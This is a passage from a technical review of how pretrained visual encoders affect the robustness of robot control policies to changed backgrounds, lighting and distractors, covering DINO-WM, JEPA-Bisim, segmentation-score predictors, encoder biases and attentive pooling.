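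On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, planning with patch features succeeded in 90% of trials. With a single CLS vector from DINO it succeeded in 44%, and with R3M in 42%. On a simulated arm-reaching task, the success rates in the same order were 92%, 60% and 40%. Zhou and colleagues also tested new wall layouts and new block shapes but did not change the background.

Later work tested DINO-WM with changed colours, and it often failed. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) includes a reproduction of DINO-WM that succeeded 94% of the time on Push-T goals taken from expert demonstrations. Success was 10% with a new background colour and 18% with a new colour for the block or the agent. However, the same system also succeeded only 12% of the time when the goals were states drawn from a random policy. The colour results are therefore evidence against the pretrained features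 only if those tests used the expert goals, because success on the random-policy goals was already low.

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes how new distractors can disrupt planning. They corrupted DINO-WM's predictions of the distractors themselves and also of the robot and the target object, which appeared to make movements that never happened. The proposed remedy is to edit the image to look more like the training scenes and have the model predict again from the edited image.

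One possible reason for this sensitivity is DINO-WM's planning objective, which sums the differences between predicted and goal encodings over every patch. A large background occupies most of those patches. If the current and goal images share the same new background, their encodings may still agree there. But the predictor was not trained on those background patches, and any error it makes on them raises the objective for an action sequence.

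### Removing the background with bisimulation

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, add a small trainable encoder between DINOv2 and the predictor. It compresses each patch from 384 numbers to 32 and aims to keep only what affects how the scene responds to actions. Their starting point is bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same reward and lead to equivalent futures. Under a given policy, the distance between states $z$ and $z'$ is

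$$d(z, z') = |r(z) - r(z')| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid z),\, P(\cdot \mid z')\big).$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward, $P$ is the distribution over next states, $W_1$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two images of the same maze with different wallpaper would have a distance of zero, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor the movement.

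Toso and colleagues drop the reward term, since DINO-WM plans towards a goal image and uses no rewards. If $w$ and $w'$ are the compressed features of two training images, and $\hat w_{\text{next}}$ and $\hat w'_{\text{next}}$ are the model's predictions of what follows, the additional loss is

$$\Big(\|w - w'\| - \gamma\,\|\hat w_{\text{next}} - \hat w'_{\text{next}}\|\Big)^2.$$

An encoder that maps every image to the same point makes this loss zero, so training also needs a term that keeps the features spread out. The usual term would preserve variation in all directions, including those that reflect the background. Toso and colleagues found that the first principal component of DINOv2's features, the direction in which they vary most, mainly reflects background and layout. They therefore require variation only in the remaining directions, so the encoder can discard the first.

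They tested the system on PointMaze, where a ball moves through a maze to a goal, with four altered backgrounds and one scene with moving coloured dots. Each condition had 50 trials. The table's average success rates for the changed scenes are calculated from the reported relative drops.

| System | Success, familiar scene | Average success, changed scenes | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
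| DINO-WM | 0.80 | 0.63 | 21.5% |
| DINO-WM, varied backgrounds in training | 0.82 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| JEPA-Bisim with DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −3.1% |
| JEPA-Bisim with iBOT | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim with SimDINOv2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 3.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim, visual encoder from scratch | 0.68 | 0.48 | 29.4% |

The negative drop for JEPA-Bisim with DINOv2 is about one extra success in 50 trials, so it means no measurable loss rather than an improvement. DINO-WM's losses ranged from 2.5% with the moving dots to 40% with the most heavily altered background. SimDINOv2, a variant of DINOv2, lost almost nothing but succeeded less often in the changed scenes than plain DINO-WM, which again shows that a small relative drop can mislead.

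The second row is directly relevant to Jones and colleagues' explanation because it keeps the frozen encoder and changes only the training data. Toso and colleagues changed the background in 40% of the training trajectories. DINO-WM then lost no performance on two of the altered backgrounds, but it still lost 22% on the most extreme one, which went beyond the variation in training. More varied training data protected the planner mostly within the range of variation that the data covered.

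The last row suggests that bisimulation needs good features. With a visual encoder trained from scratch, JEPA-Bisim lost more than DINO-WM did without bisimulation. This makes sense because all of JEPA-Bisim's training images had the original background, so the loss never compared the same state against two backgrounds and could not directly teach the encoder to ignore the difference. Its robustness with pretrained features probably comes from compression and from being able to discard a direction that pretraining had already associated with the background. The experiment does not show whether frozen DINOv2 features make a planner more robust than learned ones, because it includes no plain planner with an encoder trained from scratch.

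JEPA-Bisim's absolute advantage was smaller on Push-T, where Toso and colleagues trained both systems on only 1,000 samples. DINO-WM's success fell from 0.48 to an average of about 0.25 in the changed scenes, a relative drop of 47.6%, while JEPA-Bisim's fell from 0.36 to about 0.33, a relative drop of 7.8%.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) instead separates the parts of the scene that the agent can control from those it cannot, and assumes that distractors are among the parts it cannot control. That assumption suits wallpaper and passing shadows, but it would need care in a task like Jones and colleagues' motorway, where the agent does not control the other cars but has to avoid them.

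## Properties of an encoder that predict robustness

Burns and colleagues ran 9,000 evaluations in altered simulated scenes to rank 15 encoders by robustness. Ranking a new encoder the same way would require training and testing another 60 policies. If a property of the encoder predicted robustness, researchers could compare encoders before training any policies, and encoder developers would know what to aim for.

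Researchers test whether a property predicts robustness by measuring it in each encoder, measuring the success of policies built on the same encoders, and correlating the two. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the relationship fits a straight line, and its square, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in success that the line accounts for. Spearman's $\rho$ compares only the rank orders, which is enough for choosing between encoders. In *What Makes Certain Pre-Trained Visual Representations Better for Robotic Learning?*, Hsu et al. (2022) correlated properties of encoders with success after behaviour cloning. Most later studies also use cloned policies, so their predictors may not carry over to agents trained with reinforcement learning.

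### The segmentation score

The best-known predictor comes from the attention layers of a vision transformer. Each layer has several heads, and each head updates the CLS token by mixing in information from the patches. The weight on patch $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

where the network computes $q$ from the CLS token and $k_i$ from the patch, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Arranged in the patches' original positions, the weights form a coarse map of the regions that contribute most to the global feature.

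Burns and colleagues take this map from the last attention layer, average it over the heads, enlarge it to the size of the image and convert it into a mask that marks the object. They then compare the mask with the true outline, using labelled everyday photographs from a collection called PASCAL VOC. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $B$ the set in the true outline, the segmentation score is their Jaccard index:

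$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and the mask covers 80, of which 60 lie on the object. The object and mask together cover 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Computing it requires no further training and no robot images. Burns and colleagues call the ability to outline objects "emergent" because it appears in networks such as DINO that were not trained for it.

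Burns and colleagues found that, among their ten transformers, those with higher segmentation scores had higher success in altered scenes. They describe the correlation as strong by both $R^2$ and Spearman's $\rho$. One plausible reason is that a global feature that draws mostly on patches showing objects should change less when the tabletop texture changes.

When Burns and colleagues plotted success against the number of added objects, the transformers with the highest segmentation scores kept the highest success, even though an encoder that picks out objects well might also pick out the distractors. They report that distractors reduced accuracy by 37% for encoders that segment well and by 85% for those that do not. In one of their examples, MVP's attention moved to a box of sugar added to the scene.

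### ImageNet accuracy and shape bias

Burns and colleagues also tested three predictors that researchers use for image classifiers, including success in the training scene and ImageNet accuracy. Success in the training scene was positively related to success in altered scenes, with clear exceptions such as the early version of MVP. ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a linear classifier on the frozen features, predicted robustness poorly among transformers.

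Shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape rather than texture to recognise objects. The test uses images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. In image classification, training convolutional networks to rely more on shape makes them more robust. Burns and colleagues found little relationship between shape bias and robustness among transformers but a promisingly strong one among ResNets. The DINO-trained transformer was much more robust than the DINO-trained ResNet-50, even though only the ResNet had a strong shape bias. Burns and colleagues suggest that transformers may not need shape bias because they keep the same spatial resolution in every layer, while a ResNet's resolution shrinks.

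The ResNet result is based on only three ResNets. Measuring shape bias or ImageNet accuracy requires a trained classifier, and none was available for R3M, VIP or the three masked autoencoders. Two unrelated rankings of three items agree perfectly by chance one time in six.

The segmentation score covered all ten transformers, but the other measures covered only seven. The missing three were the masked autoencoders, including the early MVP, whose success collapsed in altered scenes. Extreme values can strengthen a correlation considerably, so including these encoders may have favored the segmentation score. A fairer comparison would calculate all the correlations on the same seven networks.

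### When fine-tuning changes the encoder

ImageNet accuracy was a much better predictor for the model-based agents of Jones and colleagues, who correlated three measurements with return under the hardest change in each environment. That change was darkness and heavy fog in driving and the darker table in the tabletop task. The correlations in the table are Pearson's $r$.

| Measurement | Driving | Tabletop |
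|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Return in the training scene | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Jones and colleagues tested DINOv2 and CLIP encoders, each frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned. To measure ImageNet accuracy after control training, they labelled each test photograph based on the five labelled photographs with the most similar features. They used 20,000 photographs, 80% of them as the labelled set. Accuracy fell substantially with partial fine-tuning and was very low after full fine-tuning. They interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

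This explains why ImageNet accuracy can predict robustness in one study and not in the other. All the encoders in Burns and colleagues' main comparison were frozen, so differences in accuracy came from the pretraining methods. In Jones and colleagues' study, the differences came largely from how much of their pretraining the encoders kept while learning the control task. The fully fine-tuned encoders had forgotten the most, and their agents failed under the hardest changes. Jones and colleagues suggest that the segmentation score also partly measures forgetting here. The negative correlations with training return are consistent with this, at least in the tabletop task, where more fine-tuning raised return on the familiar table.

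Forgetting is only part of the explanation, because moderate fine-tuning lowered both scores but usually improved robustness. Jones and colleagues conclude that an encoder can lose some segmentation ability as it gains features that suit the control task better. A higher score therefore does not always mean greater robustness, even for the same network.

Differences between the two networks' segmentation scores also predicted returns poorly. Frozen DINOv2 scored 0.42 and frozen CLIP 0.34, but their agents had similar returns at the same level of fine-tuning, except when both networks were frozen, where CLIP did much worse. That gap may not be due to segmentation, because the DINOv2 agents received patch features and the CLIP agents received only a CLS token.

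Attention maps suggest that full fine-tuning changed where the CLIP agent attended when the table looked different. On the familiar table, the frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions all attended to the object the arm had to pick up. On the dark table, the first two still did, but the fully fine-tuned version's attention spread across the table. These maps are only examples, so they illustrate Jones and colleagues' account but don't test it.

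### Attention measured on the task's own images

PASCAL VOC photographs show whether attention finds objects in general, but a robot needs features from particular objects. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore measured attention on images from the expert demonstrations. They used SAM 2, a segmentation network, to outline the robot arm and the objects it handles, and calculated the share of attention that fell inside those outlines. They also calculated the entropy of the attention map, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention on patch $i$, the two quantities are

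$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{task}} \alpha_i, \qquad H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i.$$

For an image of 196 patches, $H$ is about 5.3 when attention is spread evenly over the whole image, 2.3 when it is spread evenly over ten patches, and 0 when it all falls on one.

Tsagkas and colleagues compared these measures with success on ten Meta-World tasks under new lighting and new table textures. Success correlated positively with the attention share $M$ (0.81) and negatively with entropy (−0.87). Entropy was the slightly stronger predictor even though it measures only how concentrated the attention is, not whether it falls on the target or on something else, such as a sugar box.

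The measurements cover seven transformers, with and without a pooling layer that learns which patches to use. That layer increased the attention share, lowered entropy and usually raised success in altered scenes. The measures therefore describe the encoder and the pooling together, and part of the correlation may come from the difference between policies with and without the layer. The measurements also use demonstrations from the familiar scene, so they don't show whether attention would stay on the target once a distractor appeared.

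### Predictors of success in familiar scenes

Several other studies report correlations with task success in general, rather than with robustness to distractors. The segmentation score also correlates well with general success. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.72 between the score and success on FrankaKitchen and Meta-World tasks, without altering the scenes' appearance. It takes the score from the best attention head instead of averaging over heads.

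Their design is more controlled than Burns and colleagues' because they pretrained every encoder themselves, with the same transformer size and number of images (241,000), and varied only the training method and the source of the images. DINO and iBOT, a related method that adds masked prediction, did best when trained on photographs that mostly show a single object. Training on crowded scenes reduced their segmentation ability and success in control.

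Chen, Pang and Stadie (2025), in *Thoughts and Lessons on Using Visual Foundation Models for Manipulation*, compared 11 encoders on 21 manipulation tasks. Success correlated strongly with how well an encoder's features could reconstruct edges and predict keypoints, which are distinctive points such as corners. These measures might not predict how much success drops when the scene changes, because an encoder could also preserve irrelevant edges, such as those of the wallpaper.

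A similar problem affects the predictor in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, which measures how accurately a single linear layer can predict the simulator's true state from an encoder's features. The state includes the position, orientation, shape and material of each object, the robot's joint angles and the lighting. For each quantity, the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1, and an encoder's score is its average over all the quantities. Across nine encoders and three simulators, this score correlated strongly with policy success and predicted it better than segmentation, ImageNet accuracy and shape bias did.

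One of those simulators, RoboCasa, has test scenes that differ considerably from its training scenes, so some of the evidence may be relevant to robustness. But the score is higher for encoders that represent the lighting, which is usually a distractor. In the matched-background example, the score would increase with $k_c$ as well as $k_s$. An encoder whose features ignored the lighting would score lower, even though ignoring it should make its policies more robust.

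Other proposals have had less scrutiny. *Theia* (2024) trains an encoder to reproduce the features of several existing ones, and hypothesizes that a more varied distribution of feature magnitudes helps robot learning. This variety is a different entropy from the one Tsagkas and colleagues measured, so the two findings do not conflict. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) reports a strong correlation between success and "manipulation centricity", which is roughly how much an encoder's features concentrate on the regions where the robot and objects interact.

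### How far to trust the correlations

The samples are small. At the 5% level, a correlation across ten encoders must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, and one across six must exceed about 0.81. Jones and colleagues have six versions of pretrained encoders, so their correlations with the segmentation score are of borderline significance, and the gap between these and their correlations with ImageNet accuracy could easily be chance. Testing many properties also makes false positives more likely. If a team runs independent tests at the 5% level on ten properties unrelated to robustness, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to predict it.

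The effective sample sizes are smaller still because many encoders share a training recipe. Jones and colleagues' six versions come from two networks. Burns and colleagues' ten transformers include three masked autoencoders, two versions of MoCo-v3, two DINO models, two supervised networks and CLIP. If masked autoencoders tend to have both low scores and fragile policies, the score may partly be a proxy for the recipe, and any other property that separates the same families would also correlate with robustness.

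One such property is whether pretraining trains the CLS token. Wen and colleagues point out that some methods, including masked autoencoding, leave this token untrained, which makes policies that rely on it hard to compare. An untrained CLS token could produce both a poor attention map and a poor input to the policy. This cannot explain the whole pattern, since the segmentation score also correlated with success in Wen and colleagues' policies, which use learned pooling over the patches, although that result comes from unchanged scenes.

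The score may also predict skill more than robustness. Burns and colleagues correlate it with absolute success in altered scenes, which depends partly on how well the policy performs in the familiar one. To separate the two, researchers could calculate a partial correlation, which holds familiar-scene success constant:

$$r_{so \cdot i} = \frac{r_{so} - r_{si}\, r_{io}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{si}^2)(1 - r_{io}^2)}}.$$

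Here $s$ is the segmentation score, $o$ is success in altered scenes and $i$ is success in the familiar scene. With invented values of 0.8 for $r_{so}$, 0.7 for $r_{si}$ and 0.8 for $r_{io}$, the partial correlation is 0.56, so some of the apparent link to robustness would be due to general skill. Burns and colleagues find that the score predicts how encoders rank in altered scenes better than familiar-scene success does, which suggests that it carries some extra information.

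None of this shows that improving segmentation would make a policy more robust. Showing that would require changing an encoder's segmentation ability while keeping everything else the same. Wen and colleagues come closest with SlotMIM, a training method that groups patches into objects and learns to match those groups across altered copies of an image. Trained on 241,000 images, it outperformed MVP and VC-1, which had learned from far more data. However, SlotMIM changes the training objective in several ways, and its manipulation tests were in familiar scenes. Fine-tuning did change individual networks' segmentation scores in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but robustness often moved in the opposite direction.

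Attention maps and ImageNet accuracy are also less direct measures than Träuble and colleagues' test, which checks whether a small network can still predict the cube's position from an encoder's features when the colours are unfamiliar. But they applied it only to small autoencoders trained on images of one robot's workspace, so it is unclear whether the test would rank large pretrained encoders as well.

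## Biases in the encoders themselves, and whether they reach the policy

In one example from Burns and colleagues, a sugar box drew the MVP encoder's attention. The box could harm a policy in three ways, and researchers often call all of them bias. The encoder may simply represent the box along with everything else in the picture (retained information). The box may take attention away from the object the robot has to grasp (diverted attention). Or the encoder may have learned in pretraining that such boxes go with something else, such as cupboard shelves, and so misrepresent the scene around the box (a false association).

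A general-purpose encoder ought to represent a sugar box, so retaining that information is not a mistake. Diverted attention can do harm even when the encoder represents every object correctly. In a simplified model of the last attention layer, the global feature is $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector for patch $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the target's patches hold 40% of the attention, and a new object takes half of the total, reducing every other patch's share proportionally. The target's share falls to 20%, so its contribution to the global feature halves even though its patch vectors are unchanged. A false association changes the target's own vectors, because the encoder mixes in what usually accompanied such a background in the pretraining images.

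The distinction matters because the problems have different remedies:

| Problem | Effect on the features | Possible remedy without new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retained information | The distractor adds its own signal | Demonstrations in varied scenes, so that the head learns to ignore the signal |
| Diverted attention | The target contributes less to the global feature | Pooling that weights the patches differently |
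| False association | The target's features shift towards those of something else | An added layer trained to remove the association |

### Texture and shape

Many researchers have tested encoders for bias without a policy, usually by having them classify images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the shape-bias test, which uses 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 22.1%, compared with 95.9% for people.

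Much of this preference comes from the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, where the style of a randomly chosen painting replaces each photograph's textures, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Small details seem to be more useful for classifying ordinary photographs. A network limited to regions 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the stylized ones.

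In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that these networks depend mainly on texture. They point out that the mixed images favor texture by spreading it over the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness comes partly from older training methods.

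This comparison is also uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% therefore reflects how thoroughly each method removed its cue.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias score is flawed because it ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the mixed images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original mixed images and the texture in 21%. Much of the evidence for their well-known preference for texture therefore comes from a set of images that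 they mostly failed to recognise.

An old ResNet's texture bias is a poor guide to the biases of current encoders or to the robustness of robot policies built on transformers. Burns and colleagues found little relationship between shape bias and robustness in those policies.

### Backgrounds

Tests with swapped backgrounds resemble a robot's situation more closely. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures reliance on the background, and it excludes most effects of pasting because both sets contain pasted objects. With random backgrounds, networks pretrained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points, while networks trained only on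 the nine classes lost 13 to 22.

The worst background for an object did much more damage than an average one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified normal photographs correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised accuracy on such pairs by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs. More varied demonstrations had a similar effect on robot policies in Xie and colleagues' simulated tasks.

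A classifier may be sensible to use the background, since fish usually appear in water. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) tries to separate legitimate cues from illegitimate ones by labeling visual attributes in part of ImageNet's training set as core or spurious. Graffiti is a known spurious cue for freight cars in ImageNet, because it often appears on their sides.

Encoders trained on captions have similar weaknesses. *Waterbirds* is a set of pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land, and landbirds 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CounterAnimal, a later set of natural photographs, shows 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the set, reports that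 its creators saw a significant drop in performance for CLIP models in the uncommon surroundings. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of these drops. Natural photographs of animals in unusual places may also differ in, for instance, pose or distance, which pasted images can control.

Newer encoders may be less affected, although the evidence is slight. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a planned Waterbirds test of its feature-analysis method because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the link between bird and background. The paper gives no scores for this, and the older CLIP result came from a different procedure, but it is still a reason not to assume that every modern encoder shares CLIP's 18-point gap. DINOv3 and SigLIP2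 would need their own tests, because a new version can differ from the old one in both data and training.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), the broadest recent test, found background effects in all 35 networks it included, CLIP among them. It replaced the original object in 1,137 ImageNet scenes with other objects and ranked each pairing by how differently image classifiers represent the new object and the old one. In every network, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. Nature scenes accounted for most of the decline, while in scenes of human surroundings accuracy more often rose with the mismatch. Kitchens and workshops belong to the second group, so a robot may face less of this problem than the average suggests.

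Bersch and colleagues also examined where information about the object is lost inside a medium-sized vision transformer. In some errors, many patches indicated the right object but the CLS token did not. The right class was among the top five guesses in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that switched to a runner-up when the patches supporting it were clustered together raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the same images used to choose the rule. A transformer that averages its patches instead of using a CLS token made the same kind of error.

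This is evidence that a policy reading only the global feature can miss an object that the patch features still encode. However, most of the accuracy lost as the mismatch grew came from images in which few patches showed any sign of the object, and no pooling method could recover it there.

### Learned links between cameras and subjects

These background tests do not change the pretraining data, so they cannot prove that an association in that data caused the errors. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) changed the data using cues that people can hardly see. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting instead of a random one. At 0%, the compression carries no information about the class, and at 100% it narrows the class to a small group.

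The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 at each probability level. As the probability rose, a simple classifier could read the compression setting from the features more accurately, and mismatched compression disrupted recognition more. At 100%, the features of two example classes were almost completely mixed together, and were separated by compression setting instead. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not linked these to the classes.

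The effect also occurs with natural correlations and captions. Among captioned web images with recorded camera settings, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team selected three sets of 6.4 million images with weaker, typical and stronger links between camera settings and subject, and trained networks on each with CLIP's objective. Camera settings interfered more with recognition in the networks trained on stronger links.

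Stojnić and colleagues report that the DINO family is less sensitive to these traces than encoders trained with labels or captions, but not immune. Augmentation may partly explain this, since adding DINOv2's combination of colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training of a ResNet-50 greatly reduced its sensitivity. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that encoders trained with recoloured and blurred images were among the more robust for robots.

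These traces were strongest in the early and middle layers, and a network trained on ordinary ImageNet discarded some of them in its later layers. This suggests that PIE-G's use of early layers could also pass on more information about the camera, which would matter if the robot's camera or image compression changed after training. The team did not test any policies and describes the effect on later tasks as an open question.

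Printed text could become a false cue in much the same way. Pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, often carry watermarks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identified watermarks as strong spurious signals in the images it examined. Captions also tend to repeat words visible in a picture, so an encoder trained on them might treat a printed word as evidence for the thing it names. A typographic attack tries to exploit this by attaching a misleading written label to an object. A robot could face the same problem by accident, for instance with a reused jar whose label no longer matches its contents.

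### From features to actions

All these tests measure how an encoder names things, whereas a policy mostly needs an object's position and orientation. A network that labels a duck on grass as a hen may still locate it accurately. A naming bias therefore does not necessarily cause a wrong movement, and the effect of each bias has to be tested separately in policies.

There is fairly good evidence that encoders retain irrelevant information, and that it can outweigh information about the task. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) plotted the features of 14 frozen encoders during a demonstration of picking a box out of a bin. The features hardly changed while the gripper closed, because the fingers occupy few pixels, yet the policy has to act differently before and after. Adding an encoding of the time step to the policy's input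 raised average success on this task by 16.4 points, from below 50%. This result concerns a familiar scene, but it suggests that a new tabletop, which fills far more of the image, could easily change the features more than the task does. The same paper argues that policies on frozen encoders overfit to such dominant, static parts of the scene.

Diverted attention has more direct support, from a real-robot test as well as the sugar box. Tsagkas and colleagues trained an arm to put a small blue box into a tin, using frozen DINOv3 features and 60 demonstrations without distractors. When they scattered up to seven everyday items around the scene, success fell from 87.5% to 17.5% and attention spread over every conspicuous object. Changing only the pooling step, with the encoder still frozen, recovered most of the lost performance. The patch features must therefore have kept enough information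 about the box, and the global feature was the weak point. But learned pooling can also filter out retained information, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two problems.

Burns and colleagues' screwdriver trial is weaker evidence because both the lighting and the tool's position had changed when the MVP policy failed to find the tool.

Another common explanation for fragile policies is a mismatch in viewpoint between pretraining and the robot's task. Many robots see the scene through a fixed external camera, not from the first-person view in videos of people. Yuan and colleagues' result with Ego4D does not isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the whole pretraining dataset changed with it. Burns and colleagues' results for R3M and VIP also suggest that viewpoint is not the full explanation. These encoders led in the training scenes but not in the altered ones, and the mismatch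 was the same in both, so something else must explain why new textures and lighting hurt them more.

The other explanation is that CLIP represents spatial detail poorly because its objective matches a whole picture to a whole caption. Tsagkas and colleagues use this to explain an exception in their simulated tests, where CLIP and a transformer trained on labels were more robust with their global feature than with any of the three methods for pooling local features. If CLIP's patches hold little precise information about position, better pooling can recover little. Yet CLIP's global feature gave 56.3% success on the bin-picking task, the highest of the seven transformers they compared. Weak spatial detail would also lower success on the familiar table, so it is a robustness problem only if a distractor makes the position harder to read.

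These studies contain no comparable evidence for false associations. Burns and colleagues compared finished encoders that differ in many ways, and Dasari and colleagues changed whole pretraining datasets, which alters thousands of associations at once. The drops both groups measured could come entirely from retained information and diverted attention. Stojnić and colleagues isolated an association, but only in recognition.

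A false association could still reach an action in two ways. It could make the features of a mug on a marble table resemble those of a bowl, so that a policy that treats mugs and bowls differently chooses wrongly. It could also make the encoder represent tables more strongly in general, because tables helped predict the labels in pretraining. A head trained at one table would then give the table more weight, as in the linear example where the encoder's emphasis on the background sent the policy in the wrong direction. The second route would affect even a policy that needs no object names.

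### An experiment to isolate a false association

A suitable experiment would combine Stojnić and colleagues' control over pretraining with a simple sorting task. Researchers would pretrain one set of encoders on images where mugs usually stand on wood and bowls on marble, a second set on images with the pairing reversed, and a third on images showing every object on every surface equally often. The network, objective, augmentation and number of images would stay the same. They would then freeze each encoder and train a policy on top of it, using demonstrations on a plain grey table, to put mugs on the left and bowls on the right. The demonstrations would contain no wood or marble, so they could not teach the policy to link surface and object.

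The test would place mugs and bowls on wood and marble. Reversing the pairing separates the association from the ordinary difficulty of a surface, as these invented success rates for mugs show:

| Pairing in pretraining | Mug on wood | Mug on marble | Advantage of wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs on wood, bowls on marble | 90% | 60% | +30 points |
| Mugs on marble, bowls on wood | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

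Wood's average advantage is 10 points, and this part doesn't depend on what the encoder learned about mugs. The effect of the association is half the difference between the two rows, which is 20 points. If the encoders only retained information about the table, or if marble attracted attention, wood's advantage would be about the same in both rows and half the difference would be close to zero.

The kind of mistake would also help identify the cause. If the policy relies on a false association, the robot should put mugs that sit on marble on the bowls' side, whereas a policy that has lost track of the object should also miss its grasp or drop the object. A second task with the same encoders, in which the robot lifts whatever object is present, could test whether the association affects movement as well as choice. Another check would be to add a layer trained to remove surface information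 from the features, like the one Stojnić and colleagues trained to remove traces of compression. If that layer eliminated the sorting errors without changing success on the grey table, the association would probably be reaching the robot's actions through the features.

Robotics experiments commonly run too few trials for this. With success rates around 75%, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 14 percentage points with ten trials in each cell of the table, and about 4 with 100. Each pairing would also need several separately pretrained encoders, since two training runs on the same images can produce somewhat different features. Simulation makes both practical, and a smaller experiment on a real robot could then test the largest effects.

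## Experiments that change one component: pooling, masking and fine-tuning

Researchers can also keep the encoder's pretraining the same and change one other thing, such as how the policy reads the features, what the image contains, or whether control training updates the encoder's weights. If nothing else differs, that change caused any difference in robustness. The robots and simulated arms in these experiments all learned from demonstrations, so the results may not hold for agents trained with rewards.

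### Attentive feature aggregation

Tsagkas and colleagues keep the encoder frozen and replace only the pooling step. With attentive feature aggregation (AFA), the policy head receives a weighted average of the patch features instead of the global feature, and training on the demonstrations sets the weights. If the rows of the matrix $F$ are the patch features from the encoder's last layer, AFA computes

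$$\mathrm{AFA}(q, F) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V.$$

The matrix $W_K$ turns each patch feature into a key, a vector of length $d_k$ used only for matching. Each patch's score is the dot product of its key with the query vector $q$. The softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. AFA then transforms the patch features with $W_V$ and adds them up using those weights. Several heads do this in parallel, each on 64 numbers.

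The CLS token gathers information from the patches in almost the same way as AFA, but pretraining determines its query. AFA learns $q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ from the control task and uses the same $q$ for every image.

Suppose one of 196 patches shows the target and scores 8, while the others score 0. The target then has 94% of the weight. If a new object fills one of the other patches and also scores 0, nothing changes. If it scores 6, the target's share falls to 83%, and if it scores 8, to 48%. The demonstrations contain no such object, so training never directly teaches AFA to give it a low score. The method works to the extent that the new object's key differs from the keys that $q$ learned to match.

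### Fourteen encoders with the same demonstrations

Tsagkas and colleagues tested AFA on seven ResNets and seven vision transformers, using ten Meta-World tasks with 25 demonstrations each. They trained every policy five times, then changed either the brightness, position and direction of the lights or the texture of the table. They used 30 table textures, some close to the original and others with vivid patterns. For each encoder they compared AFA with the raw global feature and two other ways of pooling local features, Spatial Softmax and TokenLearner. TokenLearner computes a map of weights from the image's features and averages the weighted features over the whole image.

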